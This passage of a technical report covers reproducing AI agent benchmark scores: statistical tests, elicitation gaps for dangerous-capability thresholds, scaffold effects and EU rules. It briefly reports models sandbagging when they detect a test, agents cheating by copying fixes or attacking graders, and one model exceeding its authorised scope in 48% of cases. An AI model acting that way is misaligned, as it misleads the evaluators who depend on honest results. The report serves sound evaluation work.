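Even when a gap has been explained, the explanation is usually a whole scaffold rather than a particular line of code. CAIS knows that Codex helps OpenAI's models, but not whether this is because of its editing tool, its prompt or the way it continues after an error. The scBench contributor could see failures in the logs but didn't measure the effect of each correction separately. For Model B, the two institutes could restore one shared component at a time, or have a single judge score both sets of saved runs. Either would take little work compared with the original 720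 runs.

Most of the problems in these first attempts lowered the score. OpenAI's models lost points in Terminus 2, Sonnet 4.5 lost them in the first Inspect version of scBench, and Epoch AI's scores rose when it improved its setup. Errors such as the leaked solutions and the overly helpful scBench prompt can also raise the score, but they are harder to notice because nobody has a reason to look for a fault in a successful run.

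## Deciding whether two results agree

Two runs of the same agent rarely give the same score. A team that has rebuilt an agent loop therefore has to decide whether the gap between its score and the original is larger than chance would produce, and whether it is small enough to ignore. The answer depends on whether the claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark or all tasks of that kind.

### What still varies on the same tasks

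Let *p_i* be the original agent's chance of solving task *i*, and *p'_i* the rebuilt agent's chance. If each agent attempts *n* tasks *K* times each, the gap between their average scores has one of two variances:

```
D_i = p'_i − p_i      effect of the rebuild on task i

for these n tasks:        V1 = (1/n²) · Σ [ p_i(1 − p_i) + p'_i(1 − p'_i) ] / K
for all tasks like them:  V2 = V1 + Var(D_i) / n
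```

V1 contains only run-to-run randomness. When both results use the same tasks, a hard task lowers both scores, so its difficulty cancels out of the gap between them. V2 adds the interaction between scaffold and task. If the rebuild helps on some tasks and hurts on others, a different set of tasks would give a different gap.

Neither formula covers the variation between rebuilds. A second team working from the same description might write a loop that affects results differently, and more runs of the first rebuild can't measure that difference. For the same reason, adding tasks did little to stabilise the model rankings that Hardy and colleagues studied.

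Setting the temperature to zero leaves some randomness and can change how the agent behaves. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one model's average on SWE-bench Verified fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature to 20.4% at zero. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. At zero, an agent might always solve a task it previously solved 60% of the time and always fail one it previously solved 40% of the time, which increases the differences between tasks.

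Repeating runs is the better way to shrink V1, but only more tasks can shrink the second part of V2. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues calculate in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) that 100 tasks with four runs each give a 68% lower standard error than ten tasks with 40 runs each. They assume that differences between tasks account for five times as much variance as randomness between runs. This ratio is higher than they measured on the GAIA benchmark, but their lowest measured ratio still gives a 61% reduction.

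### Ten runs of one scenario

In the Singapore–Korea study, Model B succeeded in 35 of 60 runs in one pipeline and 21 of 60 in the other. If all 120 runs were independent, the usual test for two proportions would give

```
z = (35/60 − 21/60) / √( 0.467 × 0.533 × (1/60 + 1/60) )
  = 0.233 / 0.091
  ≈ 2.6          (p ≈ 0.01)
```

But each set of 60 is ten runs of each of six scenarios. An agent that fails a scenario once is likely to fail it again, so a repeat adds less information about scenarios in general than a new scenario would. Mustahsan and colleagues ran most of their agents 64 times on each GAIA question and found that 30% to 77% of the variance was between questions. If that share is ρ, *m* runs of one task are worth *m*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent runs. Ten runs are therefore worth 2.7 if ρ is 30% and 1.3 if it is 77%. If the scenarios in the joint study behave similarly, 60 runs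 carry about as much information as 8 to 16 independent ones.

Pairing results by scenario removes differences in scenario difficulty from the comparison. Baek and colleagues report that Model B succeeded in all ten runs of one onboarding scenario in both pipelines. The 14 additional successes must therefore come from the other five scenarios.

For a claim about these six scenarios only, the right test is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares runs within each scenario and then adds up the differences. It gives a z of at least 2.8, however the successes were spread over the five scenarios. This gap was the largest of six in the study, so the p-value needs correcting for selection, but it stays below 0.05 even when multiplied by six. Model B probably performed differently in the two pipelines on these scenarios.

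The data for a claim about other scenarios of this kind are six paired differences. The table shows two hypothetical ways to distribute the 14 successes.

| Extra successes per scenario | Paired t | p |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 0 | 4.7 | 0.005 |
| 10, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.4 | 0.22 |

A gap between the pipelines that appears in almost every scenario would probably appear on new scenarios too, whereas one that comes from two awkward scenarios might not. With only five scenarios, a two-sided sign test, which counts only the direction of each difference, could not reach the 5% level even if Singapore's pipeline did better on all five, since 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. A team that wants to generalise would learn more from ten new scenarios than from another ten runs of each old one.

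Ordinary benchmarks have the same problem when their tasks come in groups, such as several bugs from one software project. Miller treats each group as a cluster and accounts for correlations within it when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with several questions per passage, this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) calculates paired and clustered intervals from evaluation results.

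### How many runs a comparison needs

The number of tasks needed to detect a gap δ with 80% power, using a 5% significance level, is

```
n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · V / δ²

V = variance of the difference between the two agents' results on one task
```

Power is the chance that the test will detect a gap of that size if it exists. Near a 50% success rate, each pass-or-fail result has a variance of 0.25, so two independent results give V = 0.5. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 1,570 runs per side, and detecting a 10-point gap takes about 390. The 800 tasks mentioned earlier would give only about a 50% chance of detecting a 5-point gap.

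Running both agents on the same tasks reduces V to 0.5 × (1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between their results. If the rebuild has the same chance of success as the original on every task, *r* equals the share of the variance in results that comes from differences between tasks. The values of *r* used below, 0.3 and 0.77, are therefore roughly the ends of the range measured for that share on GAIA.

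| Correlation | Tasks for a 5-point gap | Tasks for a 10-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (unpaired) | 1,570 | 390 |
| 0.3 | 1,100 | 275 |
| 0.5 | 785 | 195 |
| 0.77 | 360 | 90 |

Pairing costs nothing if both teams publish their results task by task. With only two averages, a reader has to use the first row. (Miller's own example overstates the number needed. It gives 969 questions for a 3-point gap with a correlation of 0.5, using a variance of 1/9. The stated assumptions give 1/12, and so 727 questions.)

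Few agent benchmarks have 785 tasks, so teams usually have to repeat runs. Repeating runs is valid for claims about the benchmark's own tasks. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* estimates that, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, detecting a 2-point difference takes about nine full passes (4,500 runs) per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 (18,000 runs).

Comparing results on a single task can also take many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimates that detecting a particular model upgrade on one fixed coding task takes about 21 runs of each version, and that telling apart the agents tested on one model takes 39 to 113 runs of each. As the paper notes, a single-task experiment doesn't show how the agents compare across many tasks.

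### Showing that two scores are close enough

A small study will usually find no significant difference, because it can detect only large ones. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* warns against treating such a result as evidence that no difference exists. For example, METR's paired tests found no significant effect of moving to Inspect for three of five models, but this doesn't establish that those models' success rates were unchanged.

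Equivalence testing assumes that two scores differ by at least a set margin unless the data show otherwise. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains a common method, called two one-sided tests. Before collecting data, the team chooses the margin, say 5 points. It then tests whether the gap is above −5 and whether it is below +5, each at the 5% level. If both tests are significant, the team concludes that the scores are equivalent within the margin. Both are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

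The table applies both kinds of test to four hypothetical gaps, in percentage points.

| Gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1.4 to 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | −3.6 to 9.6 | No | No |
| 9 | 2 | 5.7 to 12.3 | Yes | No |

The second row describes a real difference that is too small to matter. The third row is inconclusive, although someone using only a significance test would probably call it a successful reproduction.

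*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on four sets of safety questions, with more than 60,000 scored evaluations and a preregistered margin of 2 points. Putting the models in a ReAct scaffold lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 points, which was statistically significant but within the margin.

But the pooled result hid larger differences. Only four of the 12 comparisons on individual benchmarks passed the equivalence test. On questions that measure sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), a scaffold that splits up each question lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These were question sets rather than long agent tasks, but averaging over models could also hide opposite effects in an agent benchmark. A team should test equivalence for the model and benchmark its decision depends on.

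Lakens bases the margin on the smallest effect that would matter. In a safety evaluation, evaluators can derive that effect from the gap between the original score and the score that would change the decision. If those scores are 42% and 50%, the margin for an increase has to be smaller than 8 points. A decrease may matter less, so the two margins need not be equal.

Any data set passes if the margin is wide enough, so the team has to fix the margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculated its margins from the data afterwards, so it claims only that they exclude large effects. One of its replications, with 33 observations, had an estimated effect of only −0.08 standard deviations but would have needed a margin of 0.43 to pass. The paper treats that result as inconclusive.

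Showing that two results are equivalent within a given margin often takes more data than detecting a difference of that size. With independent runs and success rates near 50%, a team needs about 1,710 runs per side for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 percentage points, even if the true gap is zero. If the true gap is 2 points, it needs about 3,430.

A team can also check its procedure on a case with a known answer. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples from the same model, where there is no real difference. A rebuilder could run the new agent twice, on different days. If the two sets of runs differ significantly more often than chance allows, the standard errors are too small or something outside the scaffold has changed.

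### Equal averages, different tasks

Even a successful equivalence test covers only the averages. Two agents that each solve 30 of 50 tasks may have only ten solved tasks in common, as an earlier section explained. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend for paired results, would not reveal this:

```
χ² = (|a − b| − 1)² / (a + b)

a = tasks only the original solved      b = tasks only the rebuild solved
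```

Here *a* and *b* are both 20, so χ² is 0.025, far below the 3.84 needed for significance. The test measures whether one agent solves more tasks than the other. To find out whether the agents solve the same tasks, a team has to look at *a* + *b*, the number of tasks that only one of them solved.

Some disagreement is normal because results vary even between runs of the same agent. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that one agent's score on 500 tasks had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. If results on different tasks are independent, two runs of that agent should give different results on about 112 tasks, or 22%. A rebuild that disagreed with the original on 110 tasks would therefore be no evidence that the two differ, while one that disagreed on 200 would almost certainly differ in which tasks it tends to solve.

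Repeated runs can show which tasks the rebuilt scaffold affects. Suppose both agents attempt each of 500 tasks five times. If they have the same chance of success on every task, we should expect at most about one task where one agent succeeds all five times and the other never does. If there are ten such tasks, the scaffold probably matters on most of them, and comparing the agents' trajectories on those tasks may reveal the cause.

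An average score can also hide an agent's worst results. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* ran models on randomly generated versions of its data-retrieval tasks. GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but scored 0 in its worst case, whereas the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never fell below 0.787 out of 1. A rebuilt agent loop could match the original's average score and still fail in situations that the original handled well.

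### Rates and possibilities

Evaluations of long, expensive tasks often have very few runs. In May 2026, UK AISI reported that one model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten runs, and another in three of ten. Fisher's exact test suits counts this small better than a z-test. Given nine successes in 20 runs, it calculates how often chance alone would divide them at least this unevenly between the two models. That would happen about 37% of the time, so the counts are compatible with equal success rates. They are also compatible with very different rates, because the 95% confidence intervals run from 26% to 88% for the first model and from 7% to 65% for the second.

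Suppose an outside team rebuilt the agent that succeeded in three of ten runs, and the rebuild failed all ten. Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.21, so the results don't contradict each other. The team might think it had refuted the original result if it treated 30% as the agent's true success rate, because an agent with that rate would fail ten times in a row only 2.8% of the time (0.7¹⁰). But the 30% is itself an estimate from ten runs, and Fisher's test accounts for that uncertainty. The rebuild would have to fail 16 out of 16 runs for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

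Matching success counts would also be weak evidence that the two results agree. If both agents succeeded in three of ten runs, the 90% interval for the difference in their success rates would extend about 34 percentage points in each direction, so an equivalence test could pass only with a margin too wide to be useful.

All of these calculations concern a rate, meaning how often an agent succeeds. The claim that a model can complete the attack at all needs different evidence. One success settles it, provided that someone has checked the trajectory for cheating, leaked solutions and human help. No number of failures can refute it. Failures only limit how high the success rate of the tested agent could be:

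```
upper 95% limit after n failures and no successes = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

n = 10:  26%        n = 100:  3%        n = 300:  1%
```

The same agent can get very different scores depending on how repeated attempts are counted. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, one agent solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% in all five.

If a rebuilt agent failed the network attack 100 times in a row, that result would contradict the original rate of three successes in ten attempts (p ≈ 0.0006). The most likely explanation would be a fault in the rebuild or a change in the environment or model access. But if the original successes were genuine, the model would still have completed the attack three times.

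## What a rebuilt result says about a dangerous capability

A developer deciding whether to release a model usually needs to know that it can't do something dangerous, or can't do it reliably enough to matter. Evaluations are much better at showing what a model can do than what it can't, so a rebuilt score may be enough to show that a model has a dangerous capability but add little evidence that a model lacks one.

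### Lower and upper bounds

The score *S* describes one agent. A capability threshold concerns the strongest agent that anyone relevant could build around the model:

```
C = max over (H, b) in A of S(M, H, E, b, a)

A = scaffolds and token budgets available to people who might misuse the model
```

Apart from statistical error, every honest score from an agent in A is a lower bound on *C*. No single score is an upper bound, because someone else might write a better scaffold. To conclude that the model is below a threshold τ, an evaluator needs

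```
S + e + m < τ

e = C − S, the elicitation gap
m = allowance for statistical error in S
```

Elicitation is the effort that evaluators put into getting a model to show the most it can do, and under-elicitation means that *e* is large. Evaluators can calculate *m* with the methods in the previous section, but they don't know *C*, so they can't calculate *e* and have to judge it from how hard they tried and how much similar models have improved with better scaffolds or larger budgets.

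Suppose a developer measures 20% on a set of hacking tasks, an outside laboratory measures 45% with its own scaffold, and the threshold is 50%. The developer's conclusion that the model is below the threshold holds only if the elicitation gap is smaller than 30 points. If the laboratory's successes are genuine, the gap is at least 25 points, give or take statistical error. The conclusion could still be true, but a slightly better scaffold might overturn it.

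### What a lower, equal or higher score changes

| Rebuilt score | "The model can do at least this much" | "The model is below the threshold" |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the original | The original score stands, unless its successes were not genuine | No added support |
| About equal | Better supported | Slightly better supported at most |
| Higher, but below the threshold | The lower bound rises | Weaker, because the elicitation gap was larger than it seemed |
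| Higher, and above the threshold | The lower bound rises | False, if the successes are genuine |

When the rebuild scores lower, averaging the two results would give a poor estimate of *C*, which depends on the best agent rather than a typical one. For the same reason, a developer whose own test put a model above a threshold can't clear the model by pointing to a rebuild that scored lower. The lower score is still a reason to reread the original trajectories. The original agent might have copied fixes from a project's version history, as some agents did on SWE-Bench Pro. If it did, and the rebuild had removed that history, the lower score would be the better measure of skill.

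Equal scores show that the description was good enough to rebuild the agent, but both teams may have elicited less than the model can do. For example, on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of puzzle games covered earlier, the official scaffold discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, which probably lowered its score. A second team that rebuilt this scaffold faithfully would have discarded the reasoning too, and would probably have got a similarly low score. OpenAI says it had previously traced at least one other surprisingly low score on a public benchmark to a generic scaffold that dropped the model's reasoning.

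Agreement is more informative when the teams look for improvements separately. Suppose each team has a 70% chance of finding a setting that matters. Both will miss it 9% of the time if they search independently, but 30% of the time if one team copies the other's settings. Even independent searches share some causes of error. For example, a model that detects a test might deliberately underperform (called sandbagging) in both teams' scaffolds.

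If a rebuilt agent scores higher than the original, that result can overturn a claim of safety even before anyone has explained the gap. The outside team doesn't have to reproduce the original score, but it does have to show that its agent's successes are genuine. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether cheating counted as success, so a rebuild could appear to have found a dangerous capability just because it left a loophole open. Cheating runs shouldn't count toward the lower bound on the agent's ability at the intended task, but they still deserve attention in a hacking evaluation because an agent that breaks into the grader has shown some hacking skill.

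A scaffold can also contain the solution, or much of it. The Decoder reports that with a handwritten scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar ARC-AGI-3 game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The higher score is weak evidence of the model's general ability to work out new games. It would matter for a safety threshold if the task were dangerous and an attacker could write a similar scaffold, because the attacker only needs to succeed on a particular target.

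### One fixed scaffold or the strongest available

Evaluators who want to compare models have good reason to run them all in the same scaffold. Ye and colleagues criticise two other benchmarks, PinchBench and WildClawBench, for tying evaluation to a full scaffold stack, because readers then can't attribute the performance to the model. Their own benchmark, Claw-Eval, uses one scaffold with no prompt, branch or retry rule specific to any model. If one model beats another in it, extra work on the winner's scaffold can't be the reason.

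Identical settings can suit some models better than others, as the earlier scaffold swaps showed. Claw-Eval shows this within a single scaffold. Ye and colleagues measured the share of general tasks that each model passed in all three attempts. Raising the reasoning budget from low to high increased that share by 23.6 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by at most 3.7 for GPT-5.4. Giving every model a low budget would have looked fair but put Gemini at a disadvantage. The main experiment instead gave each model the highest budget it offered, so this setting differed between models even though the scaffold was fixed.

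Epoch AI considers a standardised scaffold such as mini-swe-agent usually sufficient for comparing models, but says that assessing frontier capabilities requires leading products such as Claude Code. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* also calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities, so that evaluators don't underestimate them. This matters for dangerous capabilities because someone who misuses a model has no reason to limit themselves to a standardised scaffold.

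Epoch AI acknowledges that both choices take extra engineering work and have drawbacks, especially for reproducibility. Product scaffolds change often, so a team that installs a newer version may not be running the agent that set the record. Customising the scaffold for each model also risks what Epoch AI calls hill-climbing on the evaluation, where evaluators keep adjusting the scaffold to raise the score on those particular tasks.

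Choosing the highest-scoring of several scaffolds can inflate the reported score even when none is better than the others. If a team tries ten equally good scaffolds on the same benchmark, and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. A correct rebuild of the winning scaffold would then tend to score lower. The team can avoid this bias by choosing the scaffold on one set of tasks and reporting its score on another, as METR tries to do with its development set.

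For testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the strongest scaffold is the better choice despite these costs. A fixed scaffold can underestimate a model's capability by an unknown amount, making the model look safer than it is. Running a fixed scaffold as well is still useful, because if a newer model scores much higher than an older one in the same plain scaffold, the limits and prompts developed for the older model may no longer be adequate.

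### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that makes the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, reported results from both kinds of scaffold in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its Standard harness is a minimal scaffold that works the same way for every provider and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses context management designed by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

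The table gives Astra's scores on the Semi-Private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, along with the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
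| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The same model scored anywhere from 17.5% to 99.9%. Its worst score with the Provider Adapter was 34 points higher than its best score in the Standard harness. ARC Prize's policy is to use single runs, so differences of a point or two mean little, but the gap between the two scaffolds is far too consistent to be chance. The Provider Adapter also cost less at every reasoning level, and it used 49% fewer tokens on the combinations of game and reasoning level that both scaffolds solved.

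In the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. One possible cause is that a model without hidden reasoning has to write its thoughts into visible text, which the scaffold can keep. ARC Prize doesn't test this explanation, and a single run per reasoning level is weak evidence that the difference is real.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness tests how models compare under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter tests how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize's policy is to report the two scores separately and label each one. Readers quickly mixed them up anyway. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison, 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, set Astra's Provider Adapter score against the older model's Standard score.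 TNW had published the same comparison without mentioning this difference.

Progress between the two models is better measured by the increase from 7.8% to 62.7%, both from the Standard harness, which is still very large. The closest comparison for Astra's 99.9% is the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained for GPT-5.6 Sol with similar context features, but that score comes from the public games, which are not equally difficult.

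For a safety decision, 99.9% is the more relevant number, because OpenAI already offers retained reasoning and compaction to customers. If a dangerous-capability test had the same results and a threshold of 80%, a careful evaluator who used only the Standard harness would wrongly conclude that the model was well below the threshold. An outside team could reproduce that score exactly and reach the same wrong conclusion.

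Astra's 99.9% score doesn't establish the limit of its abilities. ARC Prize also ran Astra in a research scaffold called PRO-LONG, where it could execute code and wrote its own game parsers, planners and search programs. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. A score near 100% leaves almost no room to measure further gains from such tools, so finding the limit would require harder games.

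### When the claim is about behaviour

Some safety claims are about what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. The concern is then the model's worst behaviour in any likely scaffold, and good behaviour in one scaffold doesn't rule out bad behaviour in another. For example, OpenAI built a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in 0%. If Astra exceeded its scope in a rebuilt agent, that would show that the 0% result doesn't carry over to every agent, though it could still be correct for the original.

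*Safety Under Scaffolding* is the largest direct test of this problem in this report. Gringras compared six models' answers to direct calls with their answers in three scaffolds: a ReAct loop, a multi-agent scaffold and a map-reduce scaffold. The map-reduce scaffold splits a question among several model calls, then uses a final call to combine the answers. The main study's 60,112 scored evaluations cover social bias, truthfulness, needless refusal of harmless requests, and sycophancy.

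The ReAct and multi-agent scaffolds barely changed the average safety score, but map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 percentage points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one more bad answer per 14 questions. This average does not show that sycophancy changed in opposite directions in Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4, as described in the previous section.

The map-reduce scaffold had changed the test, because many of the questions were multiple-choice and splitting them usually removed the answer options. In a check of 150 questions, 75 had option markers before the split, but at most five inputs at any one worker position still had them. The workers therefore answered an open question, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice.

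Gringras then ran a further 4,400 evaluations to test the effect of question format. Models scored 4.8 points higher on social bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy when the same questions were open-ended instead of multiple-choice, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These differences also reflect scoring, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones. Within each format, results hardly changed when models used a scaffold that gave every worker the whole question. Models passed 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice items with or without the scaffold, and 837 open-ended items with it compared with 843 without.

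The change to open-ended questions doesn't by itself explain why map-reduce lowered the average score, since it raised the scores for bias and sycophancy. The final call probably also lost information when it matched the workers' answers to options the workers had not seen. Either way, an outside team that rebuilt the scaffold and passed the options to the workers would probably get a different safety score from the same model.

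The type of scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in results, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. This is consistent with the large scaffold effects on agent tasks, because Gringras used mostly short questions, which give a scaffold less to do, and because opposite effects on different models cancel out in an average. Gringras estimates the reliability of a combined safety score at 0.251 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, and concludes that nobody should base a release decision on such a score alone. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the pipeline and was also one of the models tested, but the map-reduce result holds when that model is excluded.

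### What rules and guidance require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is the most detailed official text on elicitation among the documents discussed here. It covers general-purpose AI models, and its safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced ones. The Commission describes the Code as a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs it commits to the measures below.

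The Code's appendix on model evaluations, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation". Signatories must use techniques that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging, such as adapting the scaffold, tools and computing budget. Their elicitation must at least match what relevant misuse actors could achieve, and it must also match how the model is expected to be used, for example with equivalent scaffolding. These two conditions roughly define the set A in the formula for *C*. On a plain reading, a company that offers its customers retained reasoning could not rely only on a test that discards the reasoning.

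The Code also requires signatories to include a safety margin for any under-elicitation that may remain when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The measure doesn't specify the size of this margin. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to fix bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a capability estimate. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods.

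The Code separately requires reproducibility, which it defines as the ability to obtain consistent results with the same data, code and evaluation conditions. This describes a rerun rather than a rebuild, so a company could meet the requirement with a score that depends on one scaffold's quirks. A rebuild fits better under internal validity, which the Code also requires, because the Code's examples of how to demonstrate it include repeating evaluations in different environments and varying individual parts.

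The Code also lets a company skip some steps for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. A scaffold that suits the reference model better could make the new model appear to qualify. The company must use a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors in this comparison.

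Before placing a model on the market, signatories must tell the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these rules, how they elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can easily miss a fault in the scaffold. A parsing error that spoils 10% of runs has only a 41% chance of appearing in them. The AI Office can request more samples, but signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. An outside team may therefore lack the details needed for a rebuild even if the AI Office has them.

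Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how far eight developers' published reports match the elicitation requirement. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations and results that allow five attempts in some tests on biological and other weapons. A sample safety framework on METR's website combines much the same elements as the Code: state-of-the-art elicitation, reproducibility, and safety margins for uncertain measurements.

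The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers automated benchmarks for language models and agents, from choosing objectives to reporting results. Its opening practices, according to a comment from Princeton University, are to define clear objectives and then select benchmarks that meet them. An evaluator who followed this advice would first have to decide whether the aim was to compare models or to find a model's limit.

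A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government evaluators behind the joint testing exercises, excludes agent evaluations and the interpretation of results from its scope. It says that many of its practices also apply to agents, but that scaffold design, reliability and sandbox configuration raise additional issues. It refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol for agent evaluations and other sources for guidance on these issues.

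## What a reproduction needs in practice

A team checking a published agent score should start as close to the original evaluation as it can, then change one thing at a time. Many of the gaps in earlier sections remain unexplained because someone changed several things at once or never had the original agent to compare with.

The steps below follow an invented example. A developer reports that its model solves 36% of 200 hacking tasks, averaged over five attempts at each, and says it would add safeguards at 50%. An outside laboratory writes its own agent from the developer's report and gets 24%. It now wants to explain the 12-point difference.

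### Before running a model

The laboratory should first write down which claim it is testing. A score of 24% contradicts the claim "this agent scores 36%" but is little evidence for or against the claim "this model is below 50%". Before collecting more data, the laboratory chooses to test the first claim and decides to count any score within 5 points of 36% as agreement.

The next step is to ask for the original code, because code settles questions that nobody thought to write down. Anthropic makes a similar point about product specifications, which two engineers can read differently when it comes to edge cases. If the developer won't share the code, the laboratory should ask for these items:

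- the exact prompts, including any messages that the scaffold sends between steps
- the tool definitions and error messages
- every limit, and what counts towards it
- the environment images, identified by digest
- the model version and access settings
- the scoring code

A team can test the environment and the grader without a model by running a reference solution, a procedure known to solve the task, in place of the agent. The AI platform Hugging Face recommends this in a guide published in November 2026, which PyTorchKR's *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026) summarises in Korean. If the reference solution fails, the fault lies in the environment or the grader.

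It also helps to test the grader with a submission that ought to fail. In the guide's example, an agent has to fit curves to the peaks in a Raman spectrum of graphene (a measurement of how the material scatters laser light) and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read off the peak heights got the expected ratio on all eight tasks. A grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks, so the guide added a check on the fitted values.

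Sample trajectories are worth requesting even when the code is available, because the team can use them to test its new loop without running a model. The team feeds the recorded model outputs into its own parser and checks that the parser extracts the same tool calls. It then feeds the recorded tool results into its scaffold and checks that the scaffold assembles the same next prompt.

In the example, the developer shares its code and 40 trajectories in confidence, and the replay reveals three differences. When a reply contains no tool call, the original scaffold prompts the model to continue, while the laboratory's ends the run. The original passes on up to 50,000 characters of a command's output, while the laboratory's cuts it off at 10,000. The laboratory's scaffold also sends the model's earlier reasoning back at each step, and the original doesn't. The replay can't show how much these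 differences matter, because the model might have adapted to them.

### The original first, then one change at a time

The laboratory now runs the original agent on its own machines. If the score were far from 36%, the cause would be the environment, the model access or the grader, and it would be too early to compare scaffolds. The agent scores 35%. Each score averages 1,000 runs, so if attempts at the same task have an average variance of 0.12, the 90% interval for the difference is about −3.5 to 1.5 points, which is inside the margin.

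A team without the original scaffold can run a public agent that has a published score on the same tasks, as the Center for AI Safety did with Codex.

The laboratory then replaces the original's components with its own, one after another.

| Version (invented example) | Score | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, as published | 36% | – |
| Original agent on the laboratory's machines | 35% | −1 |
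| With the new control loop | 27% | −8 |
| With the new context handling as well | 32% | +5 |
| With the new tool interface as well | 26% | −6 |
| With the new grader as well (the complete rebuild) | 24% | −2 |

The changes add up to −12, but one of them is positive. If the laboratory had corrected only its control loop, it would probably have scored about 32% and might have declared the result roughly reproduced, even though two other differences remained and happened to cancel each other out.

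Because the measured effect of each change depends on the order in which the changes are made, the laboratory also adds only the new context handling to the original agent, which then scores 42%. This gain of 7 points is larger than the 5 in the table, perhaps because the original loop lets runs last long enough to benefit. Although the rebuild scored lower overall, its context handling weakens the developer's case, because the developer's agent with this one improvement is 8 points below the level for new safeguards rather than 14.

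Testing every combination of the four components would take 16 versions. The grader can score saved runs, so eight sets of new runs would be enough. The laboratory uses only five sets, or 5,000 runs.

Such a table should also have a separate row for limits. PyTorchKR describes an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which OpenAI's models scored up to 29.9 points lower when the auditors replaced Codex with Terminus 2. The loss shrank when the auditors allowed more time per task, and they attribute it more to time constraints than to ability. A team that swaps scaffolds under a tight time limit is partly measuring how fast each scaffold runs.

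All versions should attempt the same tasks the same number of times, so that the laboratory can pair the results. It also makes sense to alternate between versions during the same days, so that a fault on the provider's servers would affect all of them instead of looking like an effect of one scaffold.

### Reading the disagreements

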